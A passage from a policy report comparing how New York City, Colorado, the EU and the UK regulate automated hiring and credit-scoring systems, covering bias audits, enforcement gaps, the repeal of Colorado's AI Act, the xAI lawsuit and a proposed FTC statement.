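The auditor may leave out the last row, because that group makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The auditor then repeats the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race.

The ratio of 0.70 for Black applicants is below 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", which federal officials use as a rough sign of disparate impact. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example could publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool unchanged. DCWP confirms that the law requires no action on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

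Some tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 of the men and 240 of the women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer then interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 65 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.54, but the published audit would show only the 0.92.

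### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily an applicant could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for them at 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. A student spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about any audits or notices the students had missed.

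| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York jobs open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both a notice and a report. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for a report, often without finding one. They did not apply for any jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent by email.

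The 5 per cent is not a compliance rate, because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that completed their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

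The published reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors for a companion study. According to Wright and colleagues, the auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. The interviews can't establish how often this happens, but they are reason enough not to assume that the published ratios are typical.

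### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 44 reports they could find up to November 2024. The reports covered 116 audits of particular tools and jobs, and 53 per cent of those audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

That result is closer than it looks to the nine low ratios in 386, because a full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations. If each had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about four audits in ten would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is also weak evidence against a tool, because one can occur by chance when a group is small.

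Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and DCWP does not let auditors estimate it. If the example above had another 100 applicants who gave no race, and all were Hispanic and rejected, the Hispanic selection rate would be 72 out of 260, or 28 per cent, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.55. When Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for each group, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is unrealistic. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

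Some audits reveal almost nothing about the tool. When an employer has too few records, an auditor may use test data, and DCWP does not specify what the data must contain. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would give every group about the same result however biased the tool was. Employers may also pool their records with those of other firms using the same software, so a company's published ratio may mostly describe other companies' applicants.

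Many employers may not have repeated the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023.

### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

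The state's auditors posed as members of the public and phoned 311, the city's helpline, to complain about hiring tools. The helpline misdirected 75 per cent of the calls, which never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Both work for DCI, a consultancy that produced about a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected.

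DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and how companies had posted the results. The 32 came from lists of companies that had published audits, so DCWP missed these problems among the employers that were easiest to check. It did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although both were available.

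DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and to review audits more carefully, with interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had identified.

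Sam Levine, who has since become DCWP's commissioner, around the start of 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the FTC under Lina Khan, who was its chair when it brought the Rite Aid case. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list any automated employment tools they use. Levine's strategy is to enforce existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, The Chief's article on an October City Council hearing about AI. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

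### Why employers can stay silent

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. Under DCWP's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The law therefore covers a tool if a company gives its score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each, but not if another company gives the same score 30 per cent and the interview 40. Both companies use the same software to score applicants, and neither has to explain its choice of weights to anyone.

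Publishing a bad result can also cost an employer more than withholding it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not complying at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If publishing the ratio of 0.70 added a 10 per cent chance of losing a $10 million discrimination case, the expected cost would be $1 million, so the employer would save money by not publishing even if DCWP were certain to catch it.

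Vendors face some of the same risk. An employment lawyer says in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) that courts are letting claims against makers of hiring software proceed, as in a case against Workday, but that employers remain responsible for the outcome. The federal retreat from disparate impact has probably reduced the risk from government agencies, but rejected applicants can still sue. But the risk of a lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, since about half of the published audits contain a ratio below 0.8.

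DCWP waits for complaints, but applicants have little way of knowing that a tool scored them. The agency asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant would usually learn from the employer's notice. Employers that gave notice are therefore the most likely to face an informed complaint. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study. Hello Digit's customers, by contrast, could see what had happened to them and complained daily.

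### The method or the drafting?

Any process rule has to define in advance whom it covers, unlike a ban on unfair practices, so some firms will always arrange to fall just outside its definition. But New York made this much easier than necessary. Wright and colleagues suggest covering every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. The city could also require employers that claim to be exempt to file their reasons. Banks also have some discretion over which of their methods count as models, but an examiner can ask to see the list and disagree.

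The incentive to hide bad results is harder to remove by redrafting the law, because it arises whenever a firm measures itself and the result can be used against it, as with the German banks. The city could have employers file their audits confidentially with DCWP, or a legislature could bar plaintiffs from using a published audit in court. Either change would make honest reporting less risky for employers but would deprive rejected applicants of evidence. Confidential filing would also depend on DCWP's reviewers, who found one problem where the state's auditors found at least 17.

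A process rule lets officials act before anyone is hurt, but New York gave up most of that advantage by waiting for complaints. This is the clearest fault specific to this law and its enforcement. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement. DCWP's reply cited a lack of resources, not power, which suggests that the Comptroller was right.

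A first check requires few resources. The 155 Cornell students each searched four employers, spending at most half an hour per employer, so the whole search took no more than 310 hours, about eight weeks' work for one person. Such a search cannot establish that an employer has broken the law, but it would give DCWP a list of companies to question.

The law specifies the formula for the ratio but, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out, leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A correct calculation on random numbers can therefore pass for an audit. Better drafting could fix this, for example by requiring real applicants' data and a ratio calculated at the cut-off the employer uses. Requiring a minimum ratio would turn the audit into an outcome rule, and would give employers a stronger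 reason to choose data that make their tools look fair. Colorado's legislature instead dropped the impact assessments from its own AI law.

Even a well-drafted audit of hiring software would not measure bias in human hiring decisions. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers gave up hiring tools without any enforcement. Their applicants now depend more on human recruiters, whose selection rates nobody has to audit. Whether the law has helped or harmed those applicants depends on whether the recruiters are less or more biased than the software, and the city has no figures to determine that.

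## Colorado's repealed AI Act and its replacement

In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed an act against discrimination by AI in lending, hiring, housing, insurance and other fields. The act was much broader than New York City's law, which covers one kind of software and requires one kind of figure. The legislature repealed it in May 2026, before any of its duties had taken effect. The replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027, drops most of the duties about how firms check their systems and concentrates on what firms tell people and how people can challenge a decision.

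### What the 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made an important decision about someone or was a substantial factor in it. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact from the use of an AI system. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law to impose such a duty.

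"Reasonable care" is a vague standard, much like the one the FTC applied to Rite Aid. But the Act also listed specific steps, and a court would presume that a firm which took them had been careful. A developer had to give its customers documentation on training data, known limitations and discrimination risks. A deployer had to:

- run a risk-management programme for its high-risk systems;
- complete an impact assessment of each system every year and after any substantial change, covering its purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks;
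- review each system every year to check that it was not causing discrimination;
- give a refused applicant the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a person.

Firms also had to tell the attorney general within 90 days if they discovered that a system had discriminated. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with a penalty of $20,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

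The yearly review might well have exposed the lender's fault in handling irregular pay. Unlike the bank validator's back-test, it would have included refused applicants and so shown the gap between the minority and everyone else. But if the fault had affected all groups equally, the review would not have revealed it, because the Act addressed discrimination, not error.

### Why Colorado repealed it

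Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, called it "really problematic". Lawmakers could not agree on a revision, so they moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

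On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company that makes the Grok language model, sued to block the Act. Polis signed the replacement five weeks later. The lawsuit probably added urgency, but it does not explain the repeal by itself. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Polis had already released language for a new bill in March. The bill also had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

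Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) lists risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care as the main requirements that Colorado dropped.

### One refusal under two laws

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision about education, work, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. Suppose the lender refuses the seasonal worker from the earlier example, mainly because she went two months without a pay deposit.

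| Stage | 2024 Act (never applied) | SB 26-189 (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lender uses the model | Take reasonable care, run a risk programme and assess the model's impact | Obtain the developer's documentation, if it bought the model |
| Before the decision | Tell her that it uses the system, and why | Tell her that it uses the system; a prominent public notice is enough |
| After the refusal | Give the main reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, describe the decision and the system's role, and explain how to get more information and use her rights |
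| If she objects | Let her correct data and appeal to a person, where technically feasible | Let her correct factual data and ask for human review, where commercially reasonable |
| Every year | Reassess the model and check it for discrimination | Nothing |
| If the lender discovers discrimination | Report it to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report; state discrimination law still applies |
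| Records | Keep impact assessments for at least three years | Keep proof of compliance for three years after each decision |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The largest change is in the first and fifth rows. Under the new law, the lender could wrongly refuse all 300 people, send every notice on time and comply fully. It would have no duty to compare groups, so it might never notice the gap in refusals.

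Neither Colorado's right to correct data nor the federal right to dispute a credit report helps the seasonal worker, because her data are accurate. Colorado's law also excludes "opinions, predictions, scores" from correction.

Human review could help her. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and look at the available primary evidence, and may not simply defer to the system. If she brings a signed contract for next summer, the reviewer has a reason to approve the loan. He must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. If the lender's explanation tool identified her debt instead of the missing deposits, he may begin by examining the wrong factor.

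The lender could also discover the fault through reviews. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 refused applicants ask for a review, each review costs $60, and the reviewers approve the 30 of those 200 whom the model wrongly refused. The reviews cost $12,000 and save those 30 people $12,000, so they only break even. But if somebody notices that nearly all the reversals involve irregular pay and corrects the model, 300 people a year avoid losing $120,000 in total. The law does not require anyone to look for the pattern.

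Existing state discrimination law still regulates outcomes. Developers and deployers can be liable under it for discriminatory decisions, and complying with the new law is no defence. Courts must divide liability according to fault. The new law also voids contract clauses that shift the cost of a firm's own discrimination onto the other party.

### Deceptive by definition

A breach of the new law counts as a deceptive trade practice. Unlike in the Hello Digit case, nobody has to make a false statement or mislead a customer. A lender that forgets to send a required notice commits a deceptive practice because the legislature has defined it as one. This lets the attorney general enforce a process rule using the powers of an existing consumer statute.

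The cure period weakens deterrence. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, if he thinks the firm can fix it. The penalty *F* in the earlier deterrence condition is then zero for a firm that corrects its first mistake in time, so raising the chance of detection would not make it more careful. The attorney general can skip the cure period if the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This prevents a firm from deliberately ignoring the law until someone notices, but still protects one that never checked what its software was doing.

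The attorney general will have little help finding violations. The Colorado General Assembly appropriated $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week. Individuals cannot sue under the law. New York's DCWP said it waited for complaints about hiring software because its resources were limited, and Colorado's law covers seven fields instead of one. One advantage in Colorado is that people who receive a notice after a refusal will know that software was involved.

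From January 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases the office has brought and how many firms used the cure period. That duty expires with the cure period on 1 January 2030, so the law requires only two reports.

### When software "materially influences" a decision

Colorado's equivalent of New York's weighting test is the phrase "materially influence". To meet this standard, the system's output must be more than a de minimis (negligible) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending.

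In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis":

- Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trifling, trivial or incidental. It does not become de minimis just because other factors counted for more.
- Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may fall into that category if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

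An employer that gives a software score 30 per cent of the weight, an interview 40 per cent and a written test 30 per cent falls outside New York's law. Colorado's law would cover it under Standard 1, because 30 per cent is not a trifling share. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interview and test, which together carry 70 per cent, played a significantly larger role than the score. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the department has since adopted Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October. The Chamber supports the choice.

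Standard 2 is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "de minimis". It also moves Colorado closer to California, whose rules take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human judgment. The rules don't cover a system if a person who understands its output reviews that output along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Standard 2 similarly depends on the person's knowledge, authority and use of other information, but it also depends on how large a role the output played.

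Both standards came with the same presumption. The department presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with the output. The firm can rebut this with evidence, for example that a qualified employee independently analysed substantial other information that supported the same result.

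Crenshaw correctly objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. If a loan officer studies 1,000 files carefully and agrees with the model on 900, all 900 trigger the presumption even if the model did not affect the officer's decisions. But an officer who follows every recommendation would agree on all 1,000, and a refused applicant cannot tell which kind of officer handled the file. Only the lender has records that could show this, which is a good reason to make the lender produce them. But a lender can write "independently reviewed" on every file, and someone would have to examine the files to check.

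The statute also excludes fraud prevention, so it does not cover a fraud filter that blocks a purchase. It would probably not cover most of what happened to Rite Aid's shoppers either, because entering a shop is not one of the seven fields the statute covers.

### What a firm must be able to explain

The statute requires a firm to describe the decision and the system's role in it, but doesn't mention reasons. The attorney general's draft rules of 11 August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), require the firm to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. They also require it to describe the role of any human reviewer and disclose any score that was among the main reasons, any factor that led to automatic refusal and any missing information that caused the result.

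Under the August draft, a firm would also break the law if it could not explain how its system influenced a decision or accurately state the main reasons for it. This is close to the position on complex credit models that the CFPB took in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. Colorado would apply it beyond credit, to decisions about tenants, job applicants and others.

The firm must also identify any inference that was a main reason for its decision, and the data behind it. This could have been very useful to the seasonal worker. A landlord who rejected her using the lender's model would have to write something like "we inferred from two months without a pay deposit that you had lost income". She would see the error at once and could reply that she works every summer and winter season.

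The lender may not have to write that sentence. Under the August draft, a creditor that sends the federal refusal letter needs to add only instructions for getting more information and an explanation of the applicant's rights. The federal letter can simply give "months without a pay deposit" as the reason. So credit applicants would get a less informative explanation than rejected tenants. The draft would also require more from a bank that sends a customer's card debt to collectors, one of the department's examples, than from a bank that refuses someone a loan.

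The draft also appears more lenient toward creditors than the statute. Under the statute, a federal notice suffices if it "also satisfies" Colorado's requirements, which include describing the system's role. The department could fix this by requiring creditors to disclose inferences too, which would add a sentence to a letter they already send.

The statute also entitles people to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of the data it used. The interim draft requires firms to name each source, including data brokers and employers, and presumes that a firm knows where its vendors' data came from. Crenshaw argues that the statute requires only categories of source, since asking for categories would be pointless if firms had to name every source. That argument is weak, because a category such as "employment history" describes the data, while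 a source is whoever supplied them. The complaint about cost is stronger, because a lender may buy data from a broker that bought them from several others, and tracing each item for every refusal could be expensive. But if the source isn't named, an applicant who finds a mistake doesn't know whom to ask to correct it.

Developers must give their customers the information needed for these explanations, along with known limitations and monitoring instructions. The Colorado Department of Law also asked in its August notice whether developers should have to disclose the tests they ran or say that they ran none, which is information Rite Aid never requested from its first vendor.

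### The rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law begins to apply. At the public hearing on 26 October, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups, including banks and technology firms, wanted more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The department has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust, and Crenshaw points out that this promise would not bind it.

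xAI's lawsuit may delay enforcement further. The company made four claims against the 2024 Act: that it violated free speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague, and denied equal protection of the laws. Its free-speech argument was that the ban on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's views.

The US Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. It argued that the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause by "compelling and authorizing discrimination", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The claim that the Act compelled discrimination resembles the lenders' complaint about race-conscious choices in their case against New Jersey. The claim that it authorized discrimination had a basis in the Act's text, which did not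 count the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination as discrimination.

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls the intervention the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and gave the FTC a related job, described below.

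On 27 April, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) approved an agreement between Colorado and xAI to pause the case. xAI must request an injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules, including rules under any replacement law. The pause on enforcement covers violations up to 14 days after the court decides that request, and it also applies to replacement legislation passed in the same session. If the attorney general adopted the rules on the last permitted day, xAI would have until 29 January to file, and the court would then need time to rule. Firms' duties could therefore begin on 1 January but be unenforceable for weeks or months.

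The new law drops much of what xAI and the Justice Department objected to. It contains no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so it seems unlikely to compel firms to treat people differently by race. xAI could still make the narrower complaints that "materially influence" is too vague or that mandatory disclosures compel speech. American law already requires some disclosures of this kind, since lenders must explain why they refuse credit.

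### The FTC's proposed statement

The executive order told the FTC to explain how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies when state law leads developers to alter their models' outputs, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed an answer, by a vote of 2–0. Its reasoning has four steps:

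1. People generally use AI to get accurate answers, and expect a system to aim at what they asked for.
2. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal may therefore deceive them, even if it never makes a false statement about the product.
3. This remains true if the company is trying to obey a state law.
4. Federal law overrides a state law that requires such steering, because the two conflict.

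The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites Colorado's "recently revised" Act as a law that might lead companies to steer their AI systems. In its announcement, the FTC described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

The proposed statement extends the ban on deception from a company's claims, which were at issue in Hello Digit's case, to the design of its model, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) notes. This makes an old rule about conduct an argument against a state's rules on automated decisions.

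The second step is reasonable in some cases. Suppose a company sells lenders a scoring model that it advertises as the most accurate available, then changes the weight on card limits to narrow the gap between groups. Such changes reduced accuracy in the credit card test by Blattner and colleagues, so a lender would want to know. If the seller didn't disclose the change, it would have misled its customer on a material point.

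The theory fits a lender's own model much less well. A lender that adjusts its own scores is not deceiving itself, and it rarely promises applicants that it will predict their behaviour as accurately as possible. Correcting the model's fault over irregular pay would not steer it away from accuracy either, because the correction would both improve its accuracy and narrow the gap. Calling a model accurate can also be misleading, as it would be for Earnest's model that copied past decisions.

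The third step has a more basic problem because the revised Colorado law does not require anyone to change a model's output. It requires notices, records, corrections and human review. A developer might still adjust its model for fear of a discrimination claim, but that claim would arise under older laws that the new one leaves in place. The FTC's description better fits the 2024 Act, whose repeal Polis signed seven weeks before the agency published the proposal.

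The FTC's concession that a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by truthfully disclosing its model's aims also complicates the argument for preemption. If disclosure is enough, a company could obey both a state law and the federal ban, so the two would not directly conflict. The agency would instead have to show that the state law obstructs a federal purpose. That is harder when the agency relies on a statute that is a short, general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and nearly every state has a similar one.

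Public comments closed on 31 July and included *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Adopting the proposal would not settle the preemption question, because a policy statement describes how an agency intends to enforce the law, and courts do not have to accept the agency's view. Adoption could still discourage a developer from adjusting its model, since the adjustment would certainly reduce accuracy and might bring a federal case, while the state discrimination claim it is meant to avoid might never come.

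A developer that does adjust its model could reduce both risks by disclosing the adjustment. It could add a sentence to the document describing the system's intended uses and known limitations, which Colorado's new law already requires developers to give each customer.

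## Credit scoring under the EU AI Act and the UK Consumer Duty

Colorado dropped its requirement for yearly checks on AI systems before any firm had to carry one out. The European Union has kept a longer list of duties for credit scoring but postponed them to December 2027. The United Kingdom has no AI law for finance and relies on the Consumer Duty, a general duty to deliver good outcomes for customers that has been in force since 2023, and on principles for how banks should manage their models.

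Suppose a banking group lends in Ireland through one bank and in Britain through another. The Irish bank built a machine-learning model to score applicants, and the British bank uses a copy. Each bank receives 10,000 applications a year. The model misreads months without a pay deposit, as in the earlier examples but on a smaller scale.

| Applicants | Number | Refused | Refusal rate | Wrongly refused |
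|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pay | 900 | 360 | 40% | 200 |
| Regular pay | 9,100 | 1,640 | 18% | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 200 |

The error affects 2 per cent of all applicants but 22 per cent of those with irregular pay. Without it, the bank would refuse about 18 per cent of both groups.

### The Irish bank's file

The AI Act of 2024 lists assessing people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses of AI, but exempts systems that only detect fraud. Most duties fall on the "provider", the Act's word for the developer. The Irish bank built the model and uses it on its own applicants, so it is both provider and deployer. A scorecard whose rules people wrote entirely by hand may not count as AI under the Act, so a lender like Earnest might not have had these duties for its first model.

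| Requirement | What the bank must produce |
|---|---|
| Risk management | A record, updated throughout the model's life, of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, the steps taken against them, and tests against thresholds set in advance |
| Data governance | Evidence of where the data came from, what is missing, what biases are likely, and whether the data represent the people the model will score |
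| Technical documentation | A file, ready before launch and kept for ten years, on the design, data, test results and limits, including accuracy for particular groups |
| Logging | Automatic records of the model's operation, kept for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Controls and trained staff who can interpret a score, override it and stop the system |
| Accuracy | Declared accuracy figures, plus evidence that the model copes with errors and attacks |
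| Conformity assessment | The bank's own check against these requirements, a signed declaration and an entry in an EU database |
| Post-market monitoring | A plan for collecting and analysing performance data after launch, and reports of serious incidents |

The data governance duty gives the bank its best chance of finding the fault before anyone applies for credit. If 9 per cent of applicants have irregular pay but only 2 per cent of the people in the training data do, the bank has to consider whether the data are representative enough. An American validator would have compared the same two numbers under the 2011 guidance to protect the bank from bad decisions, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to the people the model scores.

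Even so, the bank may overlook seasonal workers when it checks for the risks the Act lists. It will probably start its search for threats to fundamental rights with sex, ethnicity, age and disability. Irregular pay is none of these, though it may be more common in some of those groups. The Act also sets no minimum level of accuracy. If the bank bases its declared accuracy only on borrowers it accepted, the 200 wrong refusals won't affect that figure.

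Credit is one of the few fields in which a private deployer must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The bank has to describe which groups the model is likely to affect, how it could harm them, and what the bank will do if that happens. This assessment is the most natural place to name people with seasonal work as an affected group, though the bank may overlook them.

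Developers of high-risk AI systems could already use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The bank must show that other data would not be enough, keep the sensitive data secure, not share them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It needs no special permission to check for bias related to irregular pay, because its records already show the missing deposits.

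The bank assesses its own conformity with the Act. According to the European Union, biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone high-risk systems whose assessment can require an outside body. By contrast, New York's hiring law requires an independent auditor. German supervisors approved banks' capital models themselves, but those models still understated risk. An Irish bank that assesses itself has an interest in passing, though it risks a later inspection by the national financial supervisor and a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anti-discrimination bodies can also obtain the file, but since the amendment they have to request it through the supervisor.

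### Sixteen months' delay

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards, official guidance and national supervisory authorities were late, and keeping the original date would therefore have raised costs too much. The first reason is a good one. In Kaplow's terms, "sufficiently representative" is a standard, and the missing technical documents were supposed to turn it into something more like a rule. Without them, a bank could spend heavily on a method that its supervisor later rejected.

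The lawmakers' further claim that the changes would not reduce protection is hard to accept for the sixteen months of the delay. At 200 a year, the Irish bank would wrongly refuse about 267 people in that time, and the postponed duties might have prevented some of those refusals. Data protection law still gives refused applicants a right to an explanation, as the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed.

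A more lasting problem is the exemption for older systems. If the Irish bank's model is in use before 2 December 2027, the duties will apply only once the bank significantly changes its design. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no final deadline. Correcting the treatment of missing deposits might count as a significant change, so fixing the error could subject the bank to all the duties. The exemption therefore gives banks a reason to launch early and leave their models alone, though it should matter less each year as lenders rebuild their models to reflect changes in borrowers and the economy.

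### Four outcomes and a duty to look

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. Under its Consumer Duty, a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Duty took effect on 31 July 2023, and a year later for products no longer on sale, according to the FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports*. It applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision, according to *AI in financial services*, by the law firm HFW.

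The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) names four outcomes. For the scoring model, they would mean roughly the following:

- **Products and services.** The loan should suit the people it is designed for. If the British bank markets its loan to seasonal workers, it needs a good explanation for refusing 40 per cent of irregular earners.
- **Price and value.** The price should be reasonable for what the customer gets. If the score also sets interest rates, the irregular earners whom the bank accepts pay for a risk they don't pose.
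- **Consumer understanding.** Customers should get information they can use, including in advertisements and refusal letters.
- **Consumer support.** A customer who needs help or wants to complain should not meet unreasonable obstacles.

The bank must also monitor whether customers get these outcomes and whether some groups do worse than others. At least once a year, its board receives a report on the results and any action needed.

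Under the Duty, the groups need not be ones that discrimination law protects. People with irregular pay can be a group simply because the bank has reason to think they fare worse. This is an advantage over American disparate impact law and Colorado's 2024 Act, which would have missed the fault if it had affected all ethnic groups equally. The law firm Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* adds that the Duty could steer firms away from AI that discriminates against vulnerable customers or those with protected characteristics.

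The FCA would not need to see inside the model, because it could ask the bank what its refusal rates are by group, what gap triggers an investigation, why it chose that threshold, and what happened the last time a gap exceeded it. The Duty sets no maximum gap, so the bank could defend refusal rates of 40 per cent and 18 per cent by showing that irregular earners default more often, but in this case they do not.

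The FCA describes the Duty as an "outcomes-focused, rather than a prescriptive" regime (quoted in Mortgage Solutions, *FCA highlights insufficient testing and follow ups in accordance with Consumer Duty*, 2026). In this report's terms it is a mixture, because it aims at an outcome but also requires a process, monitoring, which firms must carry out whether or not anyone has suffered. A bank that investigated the gap and honestly misjudged it has a defence, but one that never compared the groups would be in much the same position as Rite Aid, which did not count its false matches.

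### The Bank of England's model-risk principles

The British bank must also satisfy the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, published in May 2023 and effective a year later, sets out five principles. A bank should identify its models and rank them by risk, make its board and a named senior manager responsible for them, develop and use them soundly, have independent people validate them, and limit the damage when a model performs poorly. The steps resemble the American ones, but the PRA tells banks that are judging a model's complexity to consider how explainable it is and whether its data may be biased.

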